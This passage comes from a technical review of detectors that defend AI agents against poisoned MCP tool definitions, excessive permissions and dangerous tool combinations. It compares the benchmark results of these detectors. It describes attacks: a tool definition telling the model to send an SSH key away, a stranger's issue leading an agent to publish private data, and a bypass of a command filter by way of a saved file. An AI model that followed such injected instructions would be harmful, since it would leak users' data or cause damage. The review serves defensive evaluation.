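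With these values, an "uncertain" answer always leads to a block, because only items with scores above 0.45 reach the language model. The threshold would matter only if it were higher or if the model also received items with lower scores. *SafeHarness* (2026) also uses a judge that chooses between three labels, but an uncertain verdict leads to another check to determine whether the user's request or an injected instruction caused the call.

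Two details could weaken the third stage. The published prompt has slots for a tool's name and arguments but none for its description, so a poisoned definition would have to go into one of those slots. Xing and colleagues also ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, so the same item could get different answers on different runs.

The paper's example of a poisoned definition describes a tool for adding numbers and includes an instruction for the model to send away an SSH key. According to Xing and colleagues, the rules miss it and the classifier catches it with a score above 0.98. But the first stage has rules for attention labels and `.ssh/` paths, and the example contains both, so the rules should have caught it before it reached the classifier.

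### What each stage added

Xing and colleagues used 5,258 items, of which 2,153 were attacks and 3,105 were harmless. They trained the classifier on 80% and kept 20% for testing. The published percentages fit a test set of 432 attacks and 621 harmless items, which gives these counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 432 | False alarms, of 621 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 168 | 4 | 38.89% | 97.67% |
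| Classifier alone | 404 | 14 | 93.52% | 96.65% |
| Rules, then classifier | 406 | 17 | 93.98% | 95.98% |
| All three stages, with GPT-4o-mini | 430 | 40 | 99.54% | 91.49% |
| MCP-Scan | 370 | 1 | 85.65% | 99.73% |

(One passage in the paper puts the classifier's precision at 97.67%, but that is the figure for the rules. The classifier's published recall and F1 imply 96.65%.)

Compared with the classifier alone, the full pipeline caught 26 more attacks and raised 26 more false alarms, so both classified 1,011 of the 1,053 items correctly (96.01%). False alarms nearly tripled in this test, although the paper presents the language model as a way to resolve ambiguous cases "while minimizing false positives". The abstract of the version that Xing and colleagues published in July 2026 still gives 96.01% as the classifier's accuracy.

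*VIPER-MCP* (2026) traced false alarms from Cisco's scanner to the scanner's language model, which read the tools' descriptions rather than their code and labelled tools unsafe because they could do powerful things. MCP-Guard's model isn't given the code either, which may explain the extra alarms.

By contrast, the Invariant Labs scanner MCP-Scan raised only one false alarm but missed 62 attacks, while the full pipeline missed two.

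### What the rules contribute

Running the rules before the classifier caught two more attacks but raised three more false alarms. The average delay fell from 55 to 49 milliseconds. The classifier alone already found nearly everything the rules could find, so the rules' main benefit on this test was a small gain in speed.

The first stage has to be precise because later stages never see the items it blocks, so they can't correct its false alarms. They can still catch attacks that it misses. Xing and colleagues found that their first set of keywords missed few attacks but flagged many harmless items, so they narrowed the keywords and raised the matching threshold. This lowered recall to 38.89% but left only four false alarms.

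That precision may not carry over to other data. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, Cisco's rules flagged 15.9% of malicious sessions and 16.3% of harmless ones, which is close to random guessing. A first stage with these rates would be about as likely to block a harmless tool as a malicious one, and later stages could not undo the wrong blocks.

Mattsson and colleagues had also planned a layered detector with public rules as its first filter. They dropped the rules when three trained classifiers each sorted all 142 test descriptions correctly. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle unfamiliar attacks, because a classifier could partly learn to tell MCPTox descriptions from those of public servers. In one of the classifiers, the words that counted most towards a "malicious" label included "must" and "should", which benign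 descriptions also use.

### Language models on their own

Xing and colleagues ran eight language models first as the only detector and then as the third stage. The delay is the average per item.

| Model | F1 alone | Delay alone | F1 in pipeline | Precision in pipeline | Delay in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.5% | 788 ms | 95.4% | 91.5% | 506 ms |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90.8% | 3,358 ms | 93.1% | 87.3% | 1,988 ms |
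| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 76.9% | 158 ms | 92.7% | 87.2% | 144 ms |
| Mistral 7B | 76.3% | 435 ms | 89.6% | 83.3% | 157 ms |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.8% | 168 ms | 95.4% | 92.2% | 92 ms |
| Gemma 7B | 55.3% | 414 ms | 86.7% | 77.8% | 195 ms |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.7% | 1,490 ms | 76.2% | 62.1% | 233 ms |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 22.2% | 629 ms | 83.4% | 73.0% | 333 ms |
| Average | 65.7% | 930 ms | 89.1% | 81.8% | 456 ms |

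The paper emphasises that average F1 rose from 65.7% to 89.1% and the delay halved. But the classifier alone had an F1 of 95.06% and took 55 milliseconds. Six of the eight pipelines did worse, and the other two did only slightly better. Most of the improvement over a single language model came from the classifier, and adding a weak model afterwards undid part of it.

In the pipeline, Llama 3 8B did as well as GPT-4o-mini in less than a fifth of the time, although it did far worse on its own. A company choosing a model for the last stage should therefore test it within the pipeline. The models tested are old and mostly small, and a current one might add fewer false alarms.

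### How many items reached the language model

Xing and colleagues designed the third stage for rare borderline cases and write that over 90% of traffic needs little processing, but their results are hard to reconcile with this.

The published figures imply 259 false alarms with Llama 2 13B as the third stage, compared with 17 for the first two stages. At least 242 harmless items, or 23% of the whole test set, must therefore have reached the language model. A classifier that is right 96% of the time is unlikely to score so many items between 0.45 and 0.55.

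The delays also indicate that the pipeline in the experiment probably called the language model much more often than the published rule allows. GPT-4o-mini took 788 milliseconds per item on its own and added about 457 to the first two stages, which is what we would expect if it ran on 58% of the items. This estimate is rough because network speeds vary. Anyone estimating the cost of such a detector would need to measure how often the last stage runs on their own traffic.

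The proxy also raises a privacy concern because it can see file contents and database queries. Xing and colleagues recommend running it on the user's own infrastructure, but if the third stage uses a model hosted by another company, everything that stage reads leaves that infrastructure.

### What MCP-AttackBench contains

The test items come from MCP-AttackBench, a collection of 70,448 attack samples that Xing and colleagues assembled and expanded with GPT-4. They placed each attack in a valid MCP field or message, removed near-duplicates and had people review a subset.

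| Type of attack | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak instructions | 68,172 | 96.77% |
| References to other servers | 628 | 0.89% |
| Command injection | 519 | 0.74% |
| Prompt injection | 326 | 0.46% |
| Shadow hijack | 300 | 0.43% |
| Data theft | 147 | 0.21% |
| Database injection | 128 | 0.18% |
| Puppet attack | 100 | 0.14% |
| Imitated tool names | 88 | 0.12% |
| Attention labels | 40 | 0.06% |

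A jailbreak is text that tries to make a model break its own safety rules, for example to get dangerous advice. A poisoned tool definition doesn't have to do that, and its text can be polite. The categories closest to tool poisoning (shadow hijacks, puppet attacks and attention labels) together have 440 items, or 0.6% of the collection.

The 5,258 items in the experiment are a curated selection, so their mix of types may differ from that of the full benchmark. But the full benchmark's size is almost no guide to how well it covers poisoned definitions, and a single accuracy figure for all types could hide poor results on the rare ones.

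### The same trade in AgentTrust

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compared rules with a hybrid on a related task. The system examines what an agent is about to do, such as deleting a file or sending a web request, and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". An action marked "warn" still runs, while one marked "review" is held for a person to check.

AgentTrust's rules-only version has 170 rules. In the hybrid version, a block by the rules is final. For every other action, the language model DeepSeek-V3 also evaluates the action, and AgentTrust takes the more severe of the two verdicts, so the model can't make the rules' verdict more lenient.

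Yang tested both versions on 300 scenarios written during development and on 630 written later. The false positive rate here is the share of harmless actions that got any verdict other than "allow". The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that got "allow" or "warn".

| Test set | Detector | Accuracy | False positive rate | Miss rate | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios | Rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 1.7 ms |
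| | Language model | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% | 1,345 ms |
| | Hybrid | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 1,461 ms |
| 630 scenarios | Rules | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.4% | 2.0 ms |
| | Language model | 85.1% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 1,271 ms |
| | Hybrid | 90.5% | 4.8% | 0.3% | 8.6 ms |

On the larger set, the hybrid missed 1 of 344 dangerous actions, while the rules alone missed 22. False alarms rose from 4 to 9 of 188 harmless actions. Accuracy still fell by almost five percentage points.

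Yang explains the fall by saying that both sets have more safe actions than dangerous ones, so false alarms weigh more. However, the larger set has far fewer safe actions. The counts suggest that most of the fall came from the 98 actions Yang had labelled "warn". The hybrid got 31 fewer verdicts right overall but added only five false alarms, so at least 26 of the lost verdicts must have been on actions that deserved a warning. The false positive rate leaves these out, although a user would notice if one stopped their work.

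Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 often flagged routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because it lacked information about the project's policies and test machines. Supplying that information might reduce these false alarms, but Yang did not test this.

The rules probably look better on these scenarios than they would on others, because Yang wrote both and added rules when the larger set exposed gaps. The median delay of 8.6 milliseconds also depends on the mix of actions, since more than half of the scenarios are dangerous and the rules block most of those immediately. In ordinary use, most actions are harmless and would have to wait for the language model, which took about 1.6 seconds on average.

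In a pilot on the smaller set, Yang consulted the model only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in missed attacks and about 30% of the increase in false positives. The 30% figure is puzzling, because any harmless action with one of those verdicts already counts as a false positive. But the approach is sensible if the rules reliably flag odd actions, even when they can't determine how serious those actions are.

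### When the extra alarms are worth it

Whether to add the last stage depends on the cost of a missed attack, M, the cost of a false alarm, F, and the share of items that are attacks, p. Ignoring delay and computing costs, it is worthwhile if:

M ÷ F > (rise in false positive rate ÷ rise in recall) × (1 − p) ÷ p

In the MCP-Guard test, adding the language model to the classifier raised recall by 6.0 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.2 points. Attacks made up 41% of the items, so there was about one additional false alarm for each additional attack caught, and the benefit and harm balance if a missed attack is as harmful as a false alarm. If only 2% of items were attacks, each additional attack caught would come with about 34 additional false alarms, so a missed attack would have to be at least 34 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify adding the model.

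Accepting 34 false alarms for each additional attack caught is easy to justify for a tool that can reach customer records or delete a database. A person might spend ten minutes on each false alarm, which adds up to under six hours per additional attack caught. This ratio is well suited to checking definitions before installation, because a false alarm delays one installation while a missed attack could affect every later session.

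The case for a detector that interrupts every call is weaker. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of such defences, cites tests by Jamshidi and colleagues in which the full set of protections raised the false positive rate to 21.6% and cut the share of tasks completed from 93.5% to 78.4%. Yang likewise prefers rules alone for interactive programming tools and the hybrid for production data and irreversible operations.

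Lowering the classifier's threshold also catches more attacks and raises more false alarms, but it adds no computation or delay. Xing and colleagues did not report how many attacks their classifier would catch at 40 false alarms, so their results don't establish that the language model catches more attacks for the same number of false alarms.

A classifier's threshold is also easier to adjust than a language model's. In the kernel-level study, a Qwen model acting as judge found 73.2% of malicious sessions with a false positive rate of 7.3%. When the researchers required a false positive rate below 5%, its recall fell to 0.7%, because it had given so many sessions the same confidence score that no threshold could separate them. One of the trained classifiers still found 93.6% under the same limit. A team that can handle only a fixed number of alarms a day should therefore try adjusting a classifier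 before it adds a language model.

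## Detecting permissions that a task does not need

A mail summariser that can also send and delete messages may have an honest definition and sound code, so a scanner that looks for planted instructions or security flaws would probably pass it. To find the excess permissions, a detector has to infer that the tool can read, send and delete messages, then compare that with what the task needs, which is only to read them.

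Identifying what a tool can do is easier to automate than identifying what a task needs. A tool's capabilities can be determined from its code, definition and behaviour, but the task may be described only in a sentence of prose, or the user may not have requested it yet. Many detectors therefore only list powerful capabilities. Li and colleagues counted calls to sensitive functions without checking whether each server needed them. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) uses a language model to find tools that can take in outside text, read private data or send data over a network, but it also does not compare these capabilities with a task.

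### From code to a risk score

The toolkit mcp-sec-audit, which Huang and colleagues present in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, also stops after the first step. It works as follows:

1. The scanner searches Python code and tool definitions for keywords and regular expressions from a rulebook. For example, `subprocess.run` indicates that a server can run commands, and `open(..., 'w')` that it can write files.
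2. It assigns each match to a capability, such as `command_exec` or `file_write`, with a confidence value.
3. It calculates a risk score, which is the sum of severity weight × confidence over all the capabilities it found, and converts the score into a rating of low, medium, high or critical.
4. It suggests a restriction for each capability, such as read-only access to files.

The researchers wrote a malicious test tool that could run commands, use files and open network connections. The scanner found all three capabilities in under two seconds and gave the tool a score of 42.5 out of 100, which means medium risk.

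This calculation does not take the server's task into account. In one of the paper's examples, the scanner rates the ability to read files as a high risk for a server whose purpose is to read local financial reports. The scanner also advises the administrator to give such a server access only to the folders it needs. This is sensible, but the administrator still has to work out which folders those are.

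Huang and colleagues also ran the code and text rules on 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool definitions, and flagged 367 of them (74.7%). They report a 100% detection rate for samples with "capability indicators", but this shows only that the rules match text containing what they look for. Of the 663 matches, 283 were signs of an attack, such as injected instructions or altered parameters, rather than capabilities. The 74.7% therefore counts signs of tool poisoning as well as permissions, and does not measure how well the scanner finds excessive permissions.

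The scanner also gave low scores to a collection of 491 attack samples, with an average of 9.96. It rated 92.3% of them as low risk and the rest as medium. Huang and colleagues suggest blocking a software release when the rating is critical, but that rule would not have blocked any of these samples.

### Nine vulnerable servers and no harmless ones

mcp-sec-audit can also run a server in a sandbox. One program sends hostile test inputs to the server's tools, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records the commands, files and network connections that result. The researchers compared the two methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers:

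| Language | Servers | Flagged by static rules | Flagged in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| JavaScript | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The static rules missed every JavaScript server because the scanner cannot yet analyse that language. The sandbox does not depend on a server's language, which is an advantage because many servers use JavaScript or TypeScript.

However, the test included no harmless servers. A detector that flagged every server it could start would also have found nine out of nine.

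The scores suggest that something like this may have happened. Five of the JavaScript servers got exactly 60.7, although their flaws were different. Two were open to prompt injection through outside content, one had malicious tools, one imitated another server's name, and one used outdated packages. A monitor cannot detect a misleading name from a list of opened files. The server that executes its input as code scored only 4.6 points more than these five. The monitor most likely recorded behaviour the five servers had in common, such as starting the JavaScript runtime and loading its libraries. If so, a harmless JavaScript server would also score about 60.7, and running a few would test this.

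### Comparing capabilities with a category or a declaration

Some detectors compare a tool's capabilities with information that is easier to get than the task. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,806 MCP servers into twelve categories and found file access outside the file-system category in 787 servers (16.4%). They treat this only as a coarse signal, since some of these servers need to save files, such as those that give an agent a memory.

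Their system, MCP-FSD, therefore infers a boundary for each suspicious tool. A language model drafts a list of the folders the tool needs from its launch settings, parameters and description, and MCP-FSD adds any paths the code requires to run. For `git_add`, a tool that prepares files for saving in a code repository, the boundary allows reading and writing in the repository and reading the software libraries. MCP-FSD then puts a fake credential file outside the boundary and runs three tests:

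| Input | Sandbox enforcing the boundary | Result that confirms a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Points to the fake credential | Off | The credential appears in the response |
| Points to an ordinary file | On | The tool works normally |
| Points to the fake credential | On | The credential does not appear |

The second test matters because a boundary that blocked everything would pass the third. Huang, Tang and colleagues confirmed 150 cases this way. Their reports to developers led to 13 security advisories, including two entries for Anthropic's Git server in the public vulnerability catalogue.

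The boundary is still an estimate, because one ordinary call is not enough to establish that it covers every legitimate use. MCP-FSD also widens the boundary to fit the code, so a needless file access written into the code could end up inside it. The method is therefore better at finding tools that outsiders can make act beyond their purpose than at finding tools whose developers requested unnecessary permissions.

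Other detectors compare a tool's capabilities with what its author declares. *SkillProbe* (2026) does this for agent skills. If D is the set of capabilities in the documentation and C is the set in the code, it distinguishes four cases:

- match, where D = C
- over-declaration, where D contains more than C
- under-declaration, where C contains more than D
- mixed, where the two overlap but each contains something the other lacks

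A mail summariser that documents reading, sending and deleting, and has code for all three, would count as a match between documentation and code. But it only needs to read mail, so its ability to send and delete is still excessive.

Declarations are also often missing or wrong. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, and found evidence that half could run shell commands and 13% could access credentials. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than the skill could do. That share was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp.

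Pandey and colleagues explain that the declaration doesn't limit which tools a skill can use. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves all the others available. By contrast, the platforms for phone apps and browser extensions enforce permissions, so developers tend to ask for more than they need.

### Comparing permissions with a stated task

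*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tests the second step directly. Each of its 1,187 configurations pairs a stated task or role with a list of declared capabilities, and a detector has to flag those the task does not need. The labels mark 2,893 of the 6,734 capabilities (43.0%) as excess. The detectors see the declared list but not the code, so they would miss any undeclared capability.

The test includes five rules that match words. The permissions rule compares the verbs in the task with the level of access, so a task that only involves reading should not come with write access. The functionality rule compares subjects and might flag a calendar tool in a mail task. The other three check for specific kinds of risk that the task does not mention, such as gaining higher privileges. The combined detector flags a capability if any of the five rules does.

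| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.430 | 1.000 | 0.601 |
| Privilege escalation rule | 0.811 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Permissions rule | 0.504 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| Functionality rule | 0.538 | 0.796 | 0.642 |
| Combined rules | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.654 |
| Held-out language model | 0.594 | 0.839 | 0.695 |

The language model, Llama-3.3-70B, is "held-out" because it took no part in making the labels. Its score covers 1,182 configurations because the researchers could not match its other five replies to the declared capabilities. On the same configurations, the combined rules scored 0.648, and the 95% interval for the model's lead is 0.021 to 0.074.

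The model did better than the rules, and the combined rules did better than flagging everything, but none of these detectors is accurate enough to remove permissions automatically. The published figures imply that the combined rules flagged about three quarters of all capabilities, including about two thirds of those the task needed. The model wrongly flagged about two fifths of the needed ones. Llama-3.3-70B is now an old model, and a current one might do considerably better.

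### Why flagging everything scores well

An F1 of 0.601 for a detector that does no analysis may look surprising. The mail summariser shows how it happens. Two of its three permissions, sending and deleting, are excessive. Suppose one detector flags all three and another correctly flags only sending:

| Detector | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
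| Flags read, send and delete | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Flags send | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

An administrator who followed the first detector would remove the read permission, and the summariser would stop working. Following the second would leave the unneeded delete permission in place, but the summariser would keep working. Most administrators would prefer the second detector, although its F1 is lower.

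F1 gives no credit for correctly passing a needed permission. A detector that flags everything always has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of permissions that are excessive, p. Its score is therefore:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

Flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.601 when p is 43% and about 0.15 when p is 8%. An F1 of 0.5 would be worse than flagging everything in the first case and much better in the second, so a score means little without this baseline for the same data.

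### How the researchers labelled need

To score a detector, someone has to decide which permissions each task needs. Zhao and colleagues did this in four ways across their six sources:

| Source | Contents | Configurations | What makes a capability excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Agents from public code repositories | 298 | Two language models both judge it unnecessary |
| n8n | Workflow templates with an AI agent | 219 | Two language models both judge it unnecessary |
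| mcp | Public MCP servers | 144 | Two language models both judge it unnecessary |
| injecagent | Cases from the InjecAgent benchmark | 340 | It belongs to the attacker's tools rather than the user's |
| sweagent | Recorded runs of a coding agent | 130 | The agent did not use it in the run |
| synthetic | Cases the researchers wrote | 56 | The researchers added it to a minimal set |

The sweagent rule is questionable, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because a capability unused in one run may still be necessary. A coding agent might finish one repair without searching the repository but need to search it for the next.

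For the first three sources, the two labelling models came from different companies. They agreed on 83.2% of capabilities overall, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Source | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| crewai | 75.3% | 0.492 |
| n8n | 88.0% | 0.515 |
| mcp | 83.8% | 0.674 |

The judges agreed most often on the n8n source, but their kappa there was only moderate. Unneeded capabilities are rare in that source, so two judges who answered "needed" almost every time would agree about 75% of the time without reading closely. When the judges disagreed, Zhao and colleagues counted the capability as needed. If a detector flags a contested capability, the flag therefore counts as a false alarm, even if a person would agree that the capability is unneeded.

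The researchers also scored the two labelling models against the labels those models had produced. On 656 configurations, they scored 0.824 and 0.955, compared with 0.703 for the held-out model. Much of this lead is automatic, because a capability counts as excess only if both labelling models flagged it, so both necessarily have a recall of 1.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to build a benchmark that tests whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Two language models must confirm that every tool offered is sufficient for the task, and human reviewers then discard scenarios in which the difference in privilege is ambiguous. This makes the labels cleaner but the test easier than real use. In Xu's analysis, about 30% of Microsoft Graph tasks had no single smallest grant, and a benchmark that discards ambiguous comparisons leaves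 out many such cases.

Human labellers have the same difficulty. Xu cites FORTIS, another benchmark of excess privilege, whose annotators agreed on 193 of 200 labels. Most of the seven disagreements were about whether one broad tool or several narrow ones counted as the minimum.

### When the order of the list gives the answer

A flaw in the injecagent source made its labels predictable from tool order alone. The program that built it listed the user's tool before the attacker's tools in every configuration, and the released data kept that order. Zhao and colleagues tested a rule that keeps the first capability and flags the rest, without reading any names or permissions. It flagged all 510 excess capabilities in the 340 configurations with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1.000. The same rule had an F1 of 0.446 on crewai and 0.106 on n8n.

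The held-out model scored 0.990 on this source. It may have relied on the order of the tools or on the tools themselves, and the score is consistent with either. The combined rules, which match words rather than positions, scored 0.961, so the attacker's tools were probably also easy to recognise by topic. Shuffling each list and running the model again would show how much it relied on the order.

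The scores for each source are more informative than the overall figures:

| Source | Share excess | Flag everything | Combined rules | Held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | 24.1% | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 8.4% | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| mcp | 48.5% | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| injecagent | 60.0% | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| sweagent | 40.2% | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| synthetic | 61.7% | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |

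The high scores on injecagent and synthetic mostly reflect how the researchers built those sources. On sweagent, no detector beat flagging everything, and the model did much worse. The labels may partly explain this, because a model that correctly recognises a capability as useful loses points if the recorded run did not use it.

On the MCP servers, the combined rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. The model did better, but its lead depends on how one server is scored. That server has 622 capabilities, 337 of them excess, and makes up about a fifth of the source. An earlier version of the scoring program discarded the model's whole reply for this server because it contained a name that did not exactly match the declared list, and counted the model as having flagged nothing. That error and four smaller ones lowered the model's overall F1 from 0.695 to 0.659. Zhao and colleagues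 now leave the server out of the model's score, and the model then beats flagging everything by 0.104 on this source. If the server is included, the best detector's lead is 0.008.

Only crewai and n8n show a clear gain that can't be explained by how the data was built, and they have the lowest kappas of the three sources that language models labelled. On n8n, the functionality rule alone scored 0.514, well above both the combined rules and the language model. When excessive permissions are rare, each extra rule can add more false alarms than correct detections.

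### Running the task without the action

Experiments can also test whether a task needs a particular action. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs a skill twice on the same request, once as written and once with a suspicious action removed. One example is a skill that tracks a user's work sessions and charts them. Its instructions also make the agent send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect details about the computer.

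SkillScope first maps the skill's instructions and code into a graph of actions, and a language model picks out those that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then writes user requests that should trigger each suspicious action, such as "show my deep work graph for the last 7 days", and runs the skill in an isolated environment. A second check asks whether the request authorised the action. SkillScope reports an action if:

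the request did not authorise it, or the task still succeeds without it

For the request above, sending the report to Telegram meets both conditions, so SkillScope flags it. The same action would be legitimate if the user had asked to share the chart there, so a single verdict on the whole skill cannot be right for both requests.

Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them with excessive actions and half without. On a balanced set, flagging everything scores an F1 of 66.67%:

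| Detector | Excessive skills found, of 100 | False alarms, of 100 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100 | 100 | 66.67% |
| SkillScope | 95 | 6 | 94.53% |
| SkillScope, with a model judging need without a run | 82 | 25 | 79.22% |
| MalSkills | 86 | 12 | 86.87% |
| Skill Scanner | 81 | 26 | 78.26% |
| Caterpillar | 62 | 41 | 61.08% |

Replacing the second run with a model's judgment quadrupled the false alarms and more than tripled the misses. Four of the six existing scanners in the comparison scored below the flag-everything baseline. Their developers built them to find malicious skills, not excessive permissions, but the result shows that such scanners are a poor substitute for a permissions check.

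SkillScope confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. In the test, it wrongly flagged 6% of harmless skills. At that rate, about 3,900 of these findings would be false alarms. But Wu and colleagues checked 300 of the findings by hand and estimate that 94% are correct. The harmless skills in the test set were therefore probably harder to judge than typical harmless skills.

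The experiment still relies on language models to decide whether the request authorised an action and whether the second run met the user's goal. Its definition of need is also narrow, so a backup made before a risky edit could count as unnecessary because the edit succeeds without it.

SkillScope also examines only actions that take place during a run. If the mail summariser has permission to delete messages but never uses it, SkillScope has no action to remove and nothing to report. Finding that permission before anyone tricks the agent into using it requires comparing the token's scopes with the task.

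## Detecting dangerous combinations of tools

An agent can be dangerous even if each of its tools has only the permissions it needs. Suppose a server offers one tool that writes text to a file and another that runs commands. The second tool rejects any command that contains a forbidden word, such as the one for deleting files, but it doesn't check the contents of files that the command runs. An attacker who can steer the agent could have it save a forbidden command in a file and then run the file. A reviewer who looks at each tool separately could miss this attack because it uses both.

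Scanners that check one tool at a time can miss dangerous combinations. In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) ran five such scanners on individually harmless tools that together formed harmful chains, and the scanners flagged none.

### Why a call graph misses the link

A call graph maps which functions in a program call which others. Analysers use it to trace data from a source to a sink through several functions. But the file writer never calls the command runner, so a call graph has no link between them even if the analyser has all the code. The model calls one after the other while the agent is running, and the data passes between them through a file on disk. Other chains pass data through a database record, the state of a browser or the conversation itself.

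A scanner therefore has to build a different graph. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) links one tool to another if the first tool's output could supply data that the second needs. It first compares output and input types, which takes little compute, and then uses a language model to check whether the pairs with compatible types make sense. For example, an email reader returns text and a file reader accepts text, but the body of an email is rarely a useful file path.

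Invariant Labs (2025) points out that an agent may use any combination of its tools. A set of 20 tools has more than a million subsets (2ⁿ for n tools) but only 380 ordered pairs (n(n − 1)), so a practical scanner can examine pairs and join them into longer chains.

### Adding up capabilities

The simplest way to find a dangerous combination is to label each tool with its capabilities and look for sets that would complete an attack. Invariant Labs added this to its scanner mcp-scan in July 2025 under the name toxic flow analysis. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists two kinds of toxic flow:

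- A data leak needs a tool that brings in untrusted content, a tool that exposes private data and a tool that can send data to an attacker.
- A destructive flow needs a tool that brings in untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting files or sending money.

The attack on GitHub's server was a data leak of this kind, because the agent read a stranger's issue, fetched private data and published it. mcp-scan examines all the servers on a user's machine together, so it can find combinations that span several servers. Invariant Labs gave no accuracy figures when it announced the feature.

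*Parasites in the Toolchain* used similar labels in September 2025 to survey 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers:

| Capability | What the tool can do | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| External ingestion | Bring in text that an outsider may have written | 487 | 128 |
| Privacy access | Read private files, messages or settings | 406 | 155 |
| Network access | Send text to an outside recipient | 190 | 96 |

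The researchers had a language model propose labels based on the descriptions and input schemas of all the tools on a server, and three reviewers checked the labels. They marked 5,666 tools as potentially risky this way. They then had a real host application call these tools, with fake private data where possible, and checked the logs to see what each tool did. They confirmed at least one of the three capabilities in 1,062 tools (8.7%), on 370 servers (27.2%).

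Only two of those servers had all three capabilities and could support a complete leak on their own. The 27.2% therefore measures how common the parts of an attack are, and many of these parts are ordinary features. For example, a search tool has to bring in outside text, and a mail tool has to send text out. The figures are probably too low as a count of capabilities, because the researchers could not observe what many of the tools do. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not get, and others needed complicated setups.

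Users often connect several servers, so the researchers also built ten chains of three tools each, nine of which combined tools from different servers. They ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 runs did. The chain that never leaked data combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which a model has little reason to use together.

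The choice of model mattered even more, and its effect can't be predicted from a list of capabilities. In a separate test of one chain across several applications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked nothing in 75 runs each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75.

### How many flagged pairs are dangerous

Adding up capabilities also produces many false alarms. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured this on agent skills from the ClawHub marketplace. Their policy forbids ten combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. An expense reader with only the first capability passes, and so does a productivity skill with only the second. Together they break the policy:

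{read files} ∪ {send data} = {read files, send data}

Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed individually. These form 211,575 pairs, and the scanner flagged 47,075 of them (22.25%). A pair can match several forbidden patterns, so Wang and colleagues sampled 200 matches, 20 for each pattern, and a person judged whether each was a real risk. After weighting by how often each pattern occurs, they estimate that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% interval of 11.3% to 27.4%.

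The most common pattern, reading files and sending data, appeared in 71.6% of the flagged pairs, but only 2 of the 20 sampled matches were valid. The scanner used regular expressions to identify capabilities, and its labels for file reading agreed with a language model's labels barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.03). Some of the false alarms therefore came from wrong labels rather than from the idea of flagging combinations of capabilities.

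A user who installed ten of the individually safe skills at random would have 45 pairs and could expect about ten alarms. Perhaps two of the flagged pairs would be dangerous, assuming that the 18.2% also holds for whole pairs. That is a lot for one user to check, and most people would soon ignore the warnings.

### How SCAN-MCP builds a chain

To reduce false alarms, a scanner needs evidence that one tool's result can reach another. SCAN-MCP, the scanner described in *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), takes that evidence from a server's source code. It would handle the file writer and the command runner as follows:

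1. SCAN-MCP finds the lines that register tools, and a language model proposes the function behind each one. SCAN-MCP accepts a proposal only if fixed checks find that function at the stated place in the server's own code and can connect it to the tool's name, description, schema or call path.
2. It cuts out a slice of code for each tool, consisting of that function and the local functions it calls. It records calls to outside libraries but does not look inside them.
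3. The model summarises each slice and lists the tool's sources and sinks, using a fixed set of types and citing code. The file writer has untrusted input as a source, and the command runner has command execution as a sink.
4. For every ordered pair of tools, the model judges whether the first could supply data to the second (dataflow) or create a condition that the second needs (enablement). A saved file can supply what the command runner executes, so this pair has a dataflow link.
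5. SCAN-MCP joins the links into chains and discards those that fail a set of fixed rules, called gates.
6. For each remaining chain, the model outlines a demonstration and its expected effect.
7. For selected chains, an analyst sets up the server in an isolated virtual machine, runs the tools in order and looks for that effect.

There are six gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The model has marked each link as dataflow, enablement or both |
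| 2 | The first tool has a source that an outsider could control |
| 3 | The last tool has a sink that can affect the server or expose data |
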